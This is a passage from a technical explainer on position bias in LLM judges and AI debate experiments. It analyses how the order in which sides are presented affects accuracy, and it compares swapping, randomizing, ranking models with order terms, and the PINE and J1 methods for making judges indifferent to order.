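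The website votes are evidence against difficulty as the explanation, because people who read the full stories found the culprit slightly more often in the two where the accuser later spoke second. The six language models were also right more often on those two stories (63%) than on the others (43%). If the models had no preference for either position, the case for the truth was stronger in the debates on those stories, and the human order effect is larger than it looks. But the models may have favoured the last speaker, as the judge in an earlier experiment on sequential debates apparently did. In that case, we can't use their verdicts to judge difficulty.

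Readers' explanations support the opposite conclusion. In *The Diamond Necklace*, the thief is a guest whose pointed heels left dents in the bedroom carpet, and the rival suspect is a colonel in a baggy suit with large pockets. Of the readers who relied on physical evidence, 85% chose correctly, compared with 25% of the rest. The two stories with the correct side first accounted for 53 of the 56 explanations based on physical evidence. In *The Missing Briefcase*, the clues to the culprit are that he is a little aloof and wears a well-pressed uniform, which give a debater much weaker evidence to use. A story can be easy to solve for someone who reads it in full and studies every clue, but still be hard for the correct side to win in a debate of six short speeches.

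A first-speaker advantage is likely but unproven, and its size is unknown. Even a small one could outweigh correctness, because the correctness signal was so close to zero.

Liu and colleagues could easily have separated the two explanations by showing the culprit's accuser first to half the readers of every story and second to the other half. Swapping the two speeches within each stage would have left the debates coherent because, although they look sequential, the researchers generated each speech from a fixed plan. Each rebuttal answered the other side's accusation as it appeared in the plan, and neither responded to the other rebuttal.

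### Small models that read debates in both orders

The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues avoids this problem because the judges read every debate in both orders. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges included the small open models Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B.

The simplest results come from judges that were not told what to believe. The paper gives their accuracy by order for two of the three models.

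| Judge | Correct side first | Correct side second | Correctness signal | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.3% | 42.4% | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 67.7% | 27.3% | −0.12 | 0.86 |

Position affected Gemma's choices far more than correctness did. Gemma picked the first side in about seven of every ten debates, whether that side was right or wrong, and its correctness signal is too small to distinguish from zero. Llama's position bias is also clearly large, but it might be no larger than its correctness signal. Each figure comes from only about 100 transcripts, so a judge with no real leaning could score 42% by chance.

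Asked to choose between the same statements before reading any debate, Llama was right 74% of the time and Gemma 72%. After the debates, their averages over both orders fell to 63% and 48%. Carro and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the debates in which the correct side came second. In the two-number model, however, a position bias helps the correct side in one order as much as it hurts in the other. Setting the bias to zero and keeping only the correctness signal gives predicted accuracies of 66% for Llama and 47% for Gemma, both still below their scores before the debates. On these figures, position bias explains why accuracy depended so much on order, but not why it fell after the debates. The arguments for the false statements must also have made the judges worse at identifying the true ones.

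Carro and colleagues gave most of the judges in the experiment a belief. For each topic, they wrote a true general statement and a false one, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound, and put one of them in the judge's instructions. The debate was about something more specific, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. A judge that accepts that supersonic aircraft exist has a reason to favour the correct statement before it reads the debate.

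A belief stated in the judge's instructions adds a third influence. If its effect has size *p*, the apparent correctness signal is *c* + *p* when the belief is true and *c* − *p* when it is false. The table gives the results for judges who received the belief and no other intervention.

| Judge | Belief | Correct side first | Correct side second | Apparent correctness signal | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
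| Qwen2.5-7B | True | 89.6% | 58.6% | 1.25 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | False | 21.9% | 5.1% | −2.10 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | True | 86.5% | 53.5% | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | False | 45.8% | 19.2% | −0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 3 4B | True | 94.8% | 29.3% | 1.01 | 1.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | False | 25.0% | 10.0% | −1.65 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | True | 90.9% | 96.0% | 2.74 | −0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | False | 7.1% | 9.1% | −2.44 | −0.14 |

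For Llama and Gemma with false beliefs, the paper reports accuracy with the correct side first and average accuracy over both orders. The figures of 19.2% and 10.0% are calculated from these.

With true beliefs, Qwen and Llama both stay above 50% when the correct side comes second, so correctness narrowly outweighs position. But part of that correctness signal came from the beliefs the researchers gave them. Without any belief, Llama's correctness signal was 0.65 instead of 1.00, and its accuracy in the worse order was 42% instead of 54%. The results with true beliefs are therefore a poor guide to how these models would judge a question when given no belief about the answer.

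Averaging the two apparent signals would cancel the belief's effect if the true and false versions had equally strong effects. They probably didn't for Llama, because its average is 0.10, well below the 0.65 measured without a belief. This method can't recover the correctness signal for Qwen, and the paper doesn't split Qwen's results without a belief by order.

The false beliefs provide a check on the model, since they should change the apparent correctness signal but not position bias. Qwen's results roughly fit this, with a bias of 0.90 in one group and 0.83 in the other. Llama's estimates of 0.96, 0.86 and 0.63 are also compatible, given the number of transcripts. Gemma's range from 0.55 to 1.89, which is too wide for chance to explain easily, so its *b* describes its behavior under one set of instructions and can't be applied to another.

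Whether reading the debate improved the verdict also depended on speaker order. Gemma with a true belief was right 77% of the time before the debate. Afterwards, it was right 95% of the time when the correct side came first and 29% when the correct side came second. An experimenter who always put the correct side first would have seen only the improvement.

Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect in either group, but it may still have had one. An accuracy above 90% leaves little room for order to make a visible difference, and the data for the judge with a true belief are compatible with a position bias from about −1.1 to 0.2. A bias of −1.1, toward the second position, would be larger than Llama's bias toward the first. It would still be far too small to outweigh the apparent correctness signal of 2.74, but much of that signal came from the judge's belief.

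### What average accuracy can rule out

For most of the other judges in debate experiments, only average accuracy is available, but we can still apply the 75% rule. If the correct side came first in half the debates, accuracy in either order is at least twice the average minus 100%.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim over three rounds, one arguing that it was true and the other that it was false. Both cited sources, and the judges could ask them questions. The table compares these judges with those of Khan and colleagues and with only those judges in Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment whose instructions gave them no belief.

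| Judge | Debates | Average accuracy | Lowest possible accuracy in either order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Carro and colleagues | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Carro and colleagues | 91% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | Carro and colleagues | 90% | 81% |
| People | Khan and colleagues | 88% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | Carro and colleagues | 85% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Carro and colleagues | 79% | 58% |
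| Language model | Khan and colleagues | 76% | 51% |
| People | Rahman and colleagues | 70% | 40% |
| People | Carro and colleagues | 58% | 15% |

Position can't have outweighed correctness for any judge in the first seven rows. For the language models in Carro and colleagues' experiment, though, this may have little to do with the debates. The five commercial models were already right 85% to 93% of the time before reading any arguments, and only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Their correctness signal came largely from prior knowledge. AI debate is for questions the judge can't already answer, and on those the same position bias would compete with a weaker signal.

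Khan and colleagues' results are more informative because their judges didn't have that knowledge. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. The language-model judges had strong biases, including a large position bias in GPT-4-Base, a version of the model that the researchers used to select persuasive arguments, so the researchers had the models judge every debate in both orders. The best average accuracy for a language model was 75.6%, just above the threshold. In the worst case, that model would have been perfect in one order and right 51% of the time in the other.

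The people in that experiment judged debates on 47 questions, and their accounts of how they judged help to explain their high accuracy. The debaters could quote the story, and a tool marked each quotation that matched the text. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes, and none said they usually made up their mind after the first round. When judges were wrong, the researchers traced the cause to the correct debater's poor use of evidence in 67% of cases and to the judge's inattention in 25%, though these categories could overlap. A verified quotation gives the judge evidence that doesn't depend on who speaks first.

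If these judges had the position bias of 0.45 estimated for readers of the detective debates, an average accuracy of 88% would mean about 93% with the correct side first and 84% with it second. The gap would be 9 points instead of 22. An organiser can therefore make order matter less by giving judges better evidence, even if their preference for a position stays the same.

The size of the position effect is unknown for the bottom two rows. Rahman and colleagues' judges could have averaged 70% with no order effect, or with 100% in one order and 40% in the other. The human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment improved from 41% before the debate to 58% after it, but the paper doesn't report their accuracy by order. That 58% would be consistent with a position bias of 0.45, which would have made them right about 68% of the time when the correct side came first and 47% when it came second.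 For now, the evidence on whether position outweighs correctness for people who judge AI debates therefore comes from the detective stories, where nobody varied the order within a story.

### The same judge on easy and hard pairs

Pairs of finished answers allow the same comparison when one answer is objectively correct. For some of these tests, the published results include a judge's accuracy and how often its verdict changed after a swap (the reversal rate), but not its accuracy in each order. These two figures give a tighter limit than the 75% rule. If there are no ties, the judge was right in exactly one of the two orders on each pair where the verdict changed. The lowest possible accuracy in either order is therefore the average accuracy minus half the reversal rate. This would happen if all the reversals favoured the same position.

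On JudgeBench, the set of difficult questions that Norman and colleagues used, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the answer key 68% of the time and reversed its choice on 38% of pairs when the answers were swapped. If the 68% is an average over both orders, the model was right at least 49% of the time in each, so its position bias was at most about as strong as its correctness signal. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the key about 96% of the time, which on the same assumption means it was right at least 92% of the time in each order.

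On the altered experiment descriptions in *Tampered ML*, Claude Opus 4.6 was right in only one order on 871 of 1,858 pairs, usually when the sound design came first. If that were true of all 871, its accuracy with the sound design second would be only 53%, even if it was right in both orders on every other pair. Getting about 60 of those other pairs wrong in both orders would bring the figure below 50%. On some of the 871, the model was right only when the sound design came second, which would raise the figure a little. Position therefore probably mattered at least as much as correctness on these deliberately hard pairs, although correctness clearly dominates the model's judgments on JudgeBench.

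Whether position outweighs correctness therefore depends on both the judge and the questions. It can also vary between questions in the same test, because judges reverse their choices more often when the two answers are close in quality. Suppose a judge has a position bias of 1 on every question in a test. Half the questions are easy for it, with a correctness signal of 4, and on the other half it can't tell which answer is correct.

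| Questions | Correct side first | Correct side second | Correctness signal | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 99% | 95% | 4 | 1 |
| Hard half | 73% | 27% | 0 | 1 |
| All together | 86% | 61% | 1.14 | 0.69 |

Order hardly affects the judge's choices on the easy half of the test, but it is the only thing that affects them on the hard half. The combined figures hide this difference and suggest a judge with a moderate position bias and a clearly stronger correctness signal. The pooled estimate of position bias is also too low, because averaging percentages over questions of different difficulty shrinks the log-odds.

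An average accuracy above 75% in a debate experiment rules out a position bias that outweighs correctness over the whole set of questions, but the judge could still mostly follow the order on a minority of them. Those are likely to be the questions the judge can't answer alone, which debate is supposed to help with. To find them, researchers would have to group the questions by the judge's accuracy without the debate and report its accuracy in both orders for each group.

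## What randomizing and swapping the order achieve

Swapping the order removes position bias only if the bias adds the same amount to the log-odds in both orders, the evaluation averages log-odds across the two orders, and the swap leaves the content unchanged. Most evaluations fail the second condition because they average verdicts.

### One judge in both orders

The invented judge from the previous section, whose correctness signal *c* and position bias *b* are both 1, is right 88% of the time when the correct side comes first and 50% when it comes second. Without the bias, it would be right 73% of the time in either order.

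If the order is random, the judge's accuracy is the average of 88% and 50%, which is 69%. Neither side gains over a large set of pairs, because each is equally likely to get the favoured position. But accuracy is still lower than the 73% the judge would reach without the bias, because the bias adds 15 points when the correct side comes first and subtracts 23 when it comes second. Judging more pairs gives a more precise estimate of the 69% but doesn't raise it.

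Now suppose the judge sees every pair in both orders and gives independent verdicts. A pair scores 1 if both verdicts are right, ½ if one is right and 0 if neither is. With *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> for the accuracy in the two orders, the expected score is

*a*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + ½[*a*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *a*<sub>2</sub>) + (1 − *a*<sub>1</sub>)*a*<sub>2</sub>] = ½(*a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>),

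because the terms in *a*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> cancel. This is 69% again. The result doesn't even depend on the verdicts being independent, since the score of a pair is just the average of two numbers that are each 1 or 0. Swapping with half points therefore has the same expected accuracy as randomizing, at twice the cost.

What swapping adds is a record of which pairs changed. This judge is right in both orders on 44% of pairs and wrong in both on 6%, so it picks the same answer twice on half the pairs and is right on 88% of those. That looks as if swapping had removed the bias, but the log-odds that an agreed verdict is right are

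ln[*a*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> / ((1 − *a*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *a*<sub>2</sub>))] = (*c* + *b*) + (*c* − *b*) = 2*c*,

and *b* has dropped out. An unbiased judge that gave two independent verdicts would also be right on 88% of the pairs where they agreed. The improvement comes from asking twice, and the bias only reduces the number of pairs on which the judge agrees with itself.

The third method is to average the log-odds. They are 2 in one order and 0 in the other, so the average is 1, which corresponds to 73%. Cai and colleagues prove that under their additive model this average always equals the judge's preference without the order effect, and that averaging the two probabilities always pulls a preference toward 50%. The table shows the same judge with different amounts of bias.

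| Position bias | Accuracy with a random order, or with half points for reversals | Pairs with the same answer picked twice | Accuracy on those pairs | Probability from averaged log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 61% | 88% | 73% |
| 1 | 69% | 50% | 88% | 73% |
| 2 | 61% | 29% | 88% | 73% |
| 4 | 52% | 5% | 88% | 73% |

Cai and colleagues also prove that both averages fall on the same side of 50%, so either one picks the same winner for a single pair. The scale matters when the strength of the preference counts, as it does in a ranking.

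Averaging log-odds also requires probabilities, and many judges give only a verdict. Even when probabilities are available, extreme ones can mislead. Khan and colleagues noted that in 25% of cases, GPT-4-Turbo reversed its decision after a swap while staying more than 98% confident. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 98% when A comes first, and gives answer B 99.9% when B comes first. A's average probability is about 49%, which fits a judge that is following position. But A's log-odds are 3.9 and −6.9, and their average of −1.5 corresponds to a probability of only 18%, so a small difference between two overconfident numbers becomes a clear preference for B.

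### A judge with no randomness

Some judges give practically the same verdict every time they see the same prompt, as GPT-4o did on MT-Bench. For such a judge, 88% and 50% are the shares of pairs it gets right when the correct side comes first and second, respectively. If the bias is the same on every pair, the judge will be right with the correct side first whenever it is right with that side second. It is therefore right in both orders on 50% of pairs, in only one order on 38%, and in neither on 12%.

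| | Independent verdicts | No randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 44% | 50% |
| Right in only one order | 50% | 38% |
| Wrong in both orders | 6% | 12% |
| Accuracy with half points for reversals | 69% | 69% |
| Accuracy on pairs with the same answer picked twice | 88% | 81% |

The 69% stays the same, as the proof requires. The accuracy on agreed pairs is lower because the judge's second verdict is no longer independent of its first, and it now depends on the bias. With a bias of 2, the judge would agree with itself on only 32% of pairs but be right on 85% of those. With no bias, it would agree with itself on every pair and be right on 73%. A more biased judge looks more accurate on agreed pairs because only the clearest pairs get the same verdict in both orders. Real judges fall between the two columns, so any comparison of judges by their accuracy on agreed pairs should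 also report how many pairs those are.

### When position does more than add a constant

The bias may depend on which text comes first. In the footbridge dispute, suppose coming first adds 1.5 to the log-odds of the plaque, because a date on a plaque is striking, but only 0.5 to those of the council minutes. The correctness signal in favour of the minutes is still 1. The log-odds of a right verdict are then 1.5 with the minutes first and −0.5 with the plaque first, which average 0.5. That is a 62% chance of a right verdict, instead of the 73% that the signal alone would give, so averaging has not removed all of the advantage of coming first. A judge with a signal of 0.5 and a constant bias of 1 would produce the same two log-odds, so the error cannot be detected from them.

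Position can also change how well a judge understands the texts, and averaging the two orders doesn't correct a poor reading in one of them. In the experiment with altered research designs, models often recognised the importance of a flaw only when the sound design came first. Suppose a judge has a signal of 3 in that order and none in the other. Averaging gives a signal of 1.5, which makes the judge right 82% of the time, while a judge that understood the flaw in both orders would be right 95% of the time.

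*The Format is the Filter* (2026) describes a test in which each judge chose among five verdicts, from "A much better" to "B much better", which the researchers scored from +2 to −2. Each judge assessed 500 answers again in reverse order. The researchers calculated the preference for an answer as half the difference between the two scores, and the preference for a position as half their sum. For a DeepSeek model these were −0.52 and −0.33, so it favoured the reference answer and, less strongly, the second position.

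The researchers warn that the method can distort results near the ends of the scale. For example, a judge might have a preference of 2 for one answer and a bias of 1 toward the first position, on a scale where positive scores favor the first answer. When the preferred answer comes first, the judge would give 3, but the scale stops at 2, so it gives 2. In the other order it gives −1. The calculation then underestimates the preference as 1.5 and the bias as 0.5.

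### Why two groups gave opposite advice

Khan and colleagues recommend judging every debate in both orders. Kenton and colleagues tried this in 2024 and concluded that randomizing the answer position is enough. Judging both orders required twice as many judgments, did not significantly change mean accuracy and slightly reduced the variance. It also did not change the average position of the chosen answer, although the judges often had a position bias, which was larger in debates than when they answered questions directly.

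These results are what the arithmetic predicts. Kenton and colleagues had randomized the order in their single-order runs, so adding the reverse order could not be expected to change the mean accuracy or the average chosen position. If the first position counts as 1 and the second as 2, the judge with a signal and bias of 1 averages 1.31 whether it sees each pair in one random order or in both orders. Swapping doesn't change the judge's preference for a position, so the average position can't show whether swapping has improved the combined verdicts.

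The two groups were comparing different things. Khan and colleagues always put the correct answer first when they used a single order, according to Kenton and colleagues, who asked them. Under that design the same judge would score 88%, but only 69% if it judged both orders. Khan and colleagues therefore warn that a judge's accuracy might be artificially inflated without swapping. Swapping does correct this error, but randomizing the order would have corrected it too.

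When Kenton and colleagues reversed the speaking order, they also used new speeches, whereas Khan and colleagues kept the same ones. Average accuracy can still be estimated with new speeches. But if a verdict changes, the cause could be the order or the new arguments, so the experiment can't show how many verdicts depended on order.

Swapping's remaining advantage is precision. The table gives the typical chance error in the same invented judge's measured accuracy. Where two figures appear, the lower is for independent verdicts and the higher is for a judge with no randomness.

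| Design | Verdicts | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 128 questions, one random order | 128 | 4.1 points |
| 128 questions, both orders | 256 | 2.6 to 3.0 points |
| 256 questions, one random order | 256 | 2.9 points |

Doubling the number of questions helps about as much as judging each question in both orders. Someone with plenty of questions can therefore just randomize the order, as Kenton and colleagues did. Swapping is more useful when there are few questions, such as the 47 in Khan and colleagues' test with human judges, or when someone needs to know which verdicts to distrust.

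Organisers can also balance the orders exactly instead of leaving them to chance. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested this on a related problem, in which models chose a score from a list and favoured certain positions in it. When models read each item ten times, exactly balanced and randomly ordered lists gave scores that agreed with human ratings about equally well. In ten of 12 comparisons, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

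Randomizing the order can also distort comparisons between two methods of judging. Suppose judges have a correctness signal of 1 both in debates and when they answer questions directly, but a position bias of 2 in debates and 0.5 in direct answers. With a random order, accuracy would be 61% in debates and 72% in direct answers. Debate would seem to make judges worse at recognizing the truth, when it had only made them more sensitive to position. Since Kenton and colleagues found more position bias in debates, their comparison may underestimate how much judges learned from the debates. Reporting accuracy separately for each order would show the effect of position bias.

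### Three rules for pairs that reverse

When a judge picks different answers before and after a swap, the evaluator needs a rule for scoring the pair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual one, which is to accept consistent verdicts and record the others as ties. The alternatives are to discard the inconsistent pairs or ask for a third verdict. The table compares these rules for the judge whose signal and bias are both 1, assuming its verdicts are independent.

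| Rule | Verdicts per pair | Pairs with a winner | Accuracy on those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict in a random order | 1 | 100% | 69% |
| Both orders, reversals become ties | 2 | 50% | 88% |
| Both orders, reversals dropped | 2 | 50% | 88% |
| Third verdict from the same judge in a random order | 2.5 | 100% | 79% |
| Third verdict from an unbiased judge with the same signal | 2.5 | 100% | 81% |

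Recording ties and discarding pairs look the same here, but they lead to different rankings, because recording ties understates the gap between competitors and discarding pairs overstates it. Suppose one of two chatbots is better by 1 on the log-odds scale. An unbiased judge would prefer it 73% of the time, which is a lead of about 174 Elo points. Counting reversals as half a win for each chatbot lowers the better one's win rate to 69% and its lead to 139 points. Discarding them raises its win rate to 88% and its lead to 347 points.

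Discarding also changes the mix of questions. In the previous section's example of a test with an easy half (a signal of 4) and a hard half (no signal), a judge giving independent verdicts would pick the same answer twice on 95% of the easy questions and 39% of the hard ones. After discarding the rest, easy questions would make up 71% of the test, and the judge's accuracy would be 85%, compared with 74% without any bias, even though it would still be guessing on the remaining hard questions.

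The tie rule keeps those questions in the count, but it gives the same label to pairs of equally good answers and pairs where position outweighed a real difference. If the judge is allowed to call a tie itself, it's worth recording the two kinds separately.

A third verdict helps only if it adds new information. A judge with no randomness would repeat one of its earlier verdicts, which is equivalent to tossing a coin and brings accuracy back to 69%. A different judge is better, but the 81% in the table is optimistic because most pairs that reach the third judge are close. If the third judge shares the first judge's bias toward one position, the order in which it sees the pair may decide its verdict.

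Judging every pair in both orders can be expensive in large evaluations. Each version of Feng and colleagues' test contained 9,750 pairs, so this took 19,500 verdicts per judge. Repeating only the doubtful pairs would save money, and *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that simple classifiers can help to find them. The classifiers use a model's internal activity while it judges a pair in one order to predict whether its choice would change in the other. For all four judges tested, they did better than predictions based on other information available from the first order, including the verdict itself. This method requires access to the model's internals, and any reversal that the classifier misses is still counted as an ordinary win.

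### Order terms in ranking models

A ranking can model the order effect instead of treating reversals as ties. The Bradley–Terry model gives every competitor a score and sets the log-odds that one beats another equal to the difference between their scores. In 1977 Davidson and Beaver extended it to include an order effect within each pair. Coming first multiplies a competitor's odds of winning by a constant, about 2.7 when the bias *b* is 1. In log-odds, this becomes adding or subtracting *b*, as Cai and colleagues do in their model, DIAL. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that a model of this type should replace average win rates as the minimum standard for evaluation by paired comparison.

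The reversals that other rules discard can be used here to measure the bias. The judge with a signal and bias of 1 picks the first position twice on 44% of pairs and the second position twice on 6%. The ratio is about 7.4, which equals *e*<sup>2*b*</sup> and doesn't depend on the correctness signal. Agreements measure the signal in the same way, since right ones outnumber wrong ones by a factor of *e*<sup>2*c*</sup>.

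*BayesJudge* describes a method that uses both kinds of pair. For each pair, it multiplies the probabilities of the two observed verdicts, with the order effect added in one order and subtracted in the other, and looks for the parameter values that best explain all the verdicts. If a judge keeps choosing the second position, the method raises its estimate of the judge's bias instead of counting many ties. Real ties have a separate parameter, but the judge must be allowed to report them, because an even split among forced choices on a pair could mean that all of them are hidden ties or that none are.

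A ranking model can estimate the order effect even if no pair appears in both orders. Suppose a judge sees answer X before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X. Adding up the log-odds for the answer shown first in each comparison gives

(*s<sub>X</sub>* − *s<sub>Y</sub>* + *b*) + (*s<sub>Y</sub>* − *s<sub>Z</sub>* + *b*) + (*s<sub>Z</sub>* − *s<sub>X</sub>* + *b*) = 3*b*,

because the scores cancel. Cai and colleagues prove that this works whenever the comparisons connect all the answers and contain a loop in which the order effects don't cancel. It does assume that each answer has a single score. A judge that really preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X would look as if it favoured the first position, whereas a swapped pair would reveal no such bias.

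Without a loop of comparisons, the order effect can't be separated from quality. Suppose a developer compares each new chatbot once with the same reference chatbot and always shows the new one first. A high win rate could come from good answers or from being shown first. The new chatbots are still ranked correctly against each other, since position helps them all equally, but their lead over the reference is unreliable.

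To test DIAL on real data, Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 language-model judges, with every pair shown in both orders. They then took five order-sensitive judges and simulated a careless evaluation in which only 5% of the comparisons appeared in the less common order. A ranking that ignored the order and pooled the judges became much worse at predicting human preferences, while the version with order terms remained stable, even after they added eight artificial judges that responded only to position.

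*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that even when the orders are balanced, leaving out the order term causes an error in models that also estimate each judge's sensitivity, meaning how strongly its verdicts respond to differences in quality. Let *D* be the probability that a judge picks the first of two equally good answers minus the probability that it picks the second. When most answers are close in quality, a model without an order term estimates the judge's sensitivity at about 1 − *D*² times its true value. A judge with a bias of 1 picks the first answer 73% of the time, so *D* is 0.46 and the estimate is about 79% of the true value. For a judge that picks the first answer 90% of the time, the estimate is about 36% of the true value.

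Averaging verdicts over both orders doesn't prevent this shrinkage, and neither does averaging probabilities, as *Who can we trust?* (2026) does before fitting a ranking. Liu and colleagues measured the shrinkage in 15 judges by dividing each judge's sensitivity from swapped and averaged verdicts by its sensitivity from a model with an order term. The median ratio was 0.93, so most judges lost little, but the ratio was 0.71 for Gemma 3n E4B and 0.54 for Llama 4 Scout. An evaluation that gives less weight to judges with low sensitivity would therefore undervalue Llama 4 Scout because of its position bias.

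The correction can change practical decisions. On one collection of verdicts, Mixtral 8x7B rose from 19th to 15th of 20 judges in sensitivity. On MT-Bench, adding an order term moved GPT-4 ahead of Claude v1 to first place, which matched the ranking from human votes. Across four collections, the order term reduced the error in predicting new verdicts by 14% to 23%, but much of that gain is expected because order helps predict which answer a biased judge will choose. The error in predicting human votes on MT-Bench fell by only about 1.5%. An order term also can't make a judge useful if it hardly responds to quality. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first answer in over 99% of swapped comparisons, and in the researchers' test on separate questions its estimated sensitivity was zero even after the correction.

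Order is unusual among biases because a developer can move an answer without changing it. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* proves that comparisons alone can't separate quality from a preference for a fixed property of the answers, such as elaborate wording. A judge that always prefers the more elaborate answer will pick it in both orders, so its verdicts look consistent. In 48 sets of real verdicts, every possible split between quality and this preference fitted the data equally well, and 26 times as many comparisons didn't help. The paper proposes a solution similar to swapping, which is to present the same content in a plain and an elaborate version.

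Bias terms can also make a model less accurate when there is no bias to correct. In a simulation with an unbiased judge, a model with terms for both elaboration and position found 79% of the best answers, compared with 86% for a model without them. Part of that loss may come from the elaboration term, whose value can't be determined from the data. A developer who has judgments in both orders can check whether the reversals favor one position before adding a position term.

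### Sequential debates need a second debate

Because a reply makes no sense before the speech it answers, reversing the speaking order in a sequential debate requires a new debate in which the other side opens. The new debate contains different arguments, so averaging the two results no longer isolates the judge's bias.

Suppose a judge's log-odds for 1934 are 2 when the 1934 side speaks second and can explain the plaque, and 0 when it speaks first and never mentions the plaque. The average is 1. One explanation is that the judge favours the last speaker by 1 and both debates made an equally good case for 1934. Another is that the judge has no bias but heard the decisive argument in only one debate. In that case 2 was already the right value, and averaging halved it. To find out which explanation is right, an organiser has to read the transcripts or give the debaters enough rounds to make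 every important point whichever side opens.

Swapping roles can also mean swapping the answers the debaters defend. Khan and colleagues did this in their tournament because some answers are easier to defend, and they averaged each model's win rate over both assignments. In a sequential debate between two different models, the organiser has to vary both the assignment and the speaking order, which takes four debates per question. Two debates are enough if the debaters are copies of the same model.

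Even then, the debaters may write different speeches each time, so a single repeat can differ from the original by chance. Settling one dispute with confidence may take several debates in each speaking order. To measure average accuracy over many questions, holding one debate per question and randomly choosing which side opens is enough, for the same reason that Kenton and colleagues didn't need both orders.

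## Making the judge itself indifferent to order

Instead of averaging a judge's verdicts over the two orders, one can change the judge itself, or the way it works, so that swapping the sides no longer changes its verdict. Strictly speaking, a remedy removes the order effect only if the judge then gives the same verdict on every pair in either order and its average accuracy over the two orders is no lower than before.

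Consistency alone doesn't make a judge accurate. A judge that always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, but it is right only as often as the correct answer is the longer one. In the footbridge dispute, it would choose 1931 whenever an extra sentence about the plaque made that side's answer longer.

Some verdicts also change by chance, so anyone testing a remedy should repeat the prompts in the same order as well.

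### Letting each answer attend to the other

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, designed PINE, a method that guarantees consistency without any training. It changes causal attention and position encoding, the two parts of a language model that carry information about order.

In an ordinary model, tokens in the second answer can attend to the first answer, but not the reverse. PINE lets the tokens in each answer attend to all of the other answer. Within an answer, tokens still attend only to earlier ones, because the model would otherwise lose information about word order.

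PINE then replaces the answers' original positions. While the model processes the plaque answer, PINE treats that answer as the last text and the minutes as the text before it. While the model processes the minutes, PINE does the reverse. When the model writes the verdict, PINE measures how strongly each new token attends to each answer without position encoding, and places the answer that gets more attention closer to that token. It averages the attention over the answer's length because, in early trials, a plain sum turned the position bias into a length bias.

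The model does this in every layer. A token's initial representation doesn't depend on where its answer stands, and no later step reintroduces the prompt's order, so the output can't depend on it either. The proof doesn't cover labels. If a swap also changes which answer is called "A", the text itself changes, and the verdict might change too.

Wang and colleagues tested PINE on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions.

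| Judge | Correct answer first | Correct answer second | Average of the two | With PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 87.6% |
| Qwen 1.5 4B | 42.8% | 62.3% | 52.6% | 61.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 83.0% | 68.7% | 75.9% | 69.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 81.5% | 86.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 91.3% |

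The paper puts the typical gain on these questions at 8 to 10 points, but it compares PINE with runs that shuffled the order. Shuffled accuracy should fall between the accuracies for the two fixed orders, yet for several models it was lower than both. Qwen 1.5 32B, for example, scored 66.8% when shuffled but 78.3% and 73.6% in the fixed orders. The average of the two fixed orders is a safer baseline. Against that average, eight of the nine models gained between almost nothing and 10 points on reasoning, while Qwen 1.5 72B lost 7. Across all of RewardBench, accuracy changed by less than 2 points for seven of the nine. PINE therefore comes close to strict removal for most of these models, all of which are now old.

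An earlier method keeps order from affecting the result by blocking attention between the answers and giving both the same positions, but it makes the judge much less accurate. With this method, Llama 3 8B was right on only 56.5% of the reasoning questions. The model evidently needs to refer to one answer while reading the other.

PINE takes about twice as long as ordinary judging, so it is no faster than judging both orders. It also works only if the developer can modify the model. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025), which used PINE in a panel of judges, adds that the prompt must consist of a question, two interchangeable texts and an ending. That format was too rigid for a judge that had to weigh other judges' opinions.

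### Training the judge on both orders

A developer can also train a judge to be consistent. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one on 22,000 pairs of answers in which the better answer was known. The worse answer was either a model's response to a distorted version of the question or a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. The judge writes out its reasoning and a verdict, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to repeat what earned a reward.

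Researchers trained three versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge. The first was given each pair of answers in a single random order. The second was given each pair in both orders and received a reward for every correct verdict. The third received a reward only if it was right in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer gets half the possible reward under the first two schemes and none under the third.

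The table shows the results on about 12,700 pairs with checkable answers. It includes EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained on the same pairs by a different method. The last two columns follow from the accuracies the paper gives for each order.

| Judge | Average accuracy | Right in both orders | Right in only one | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
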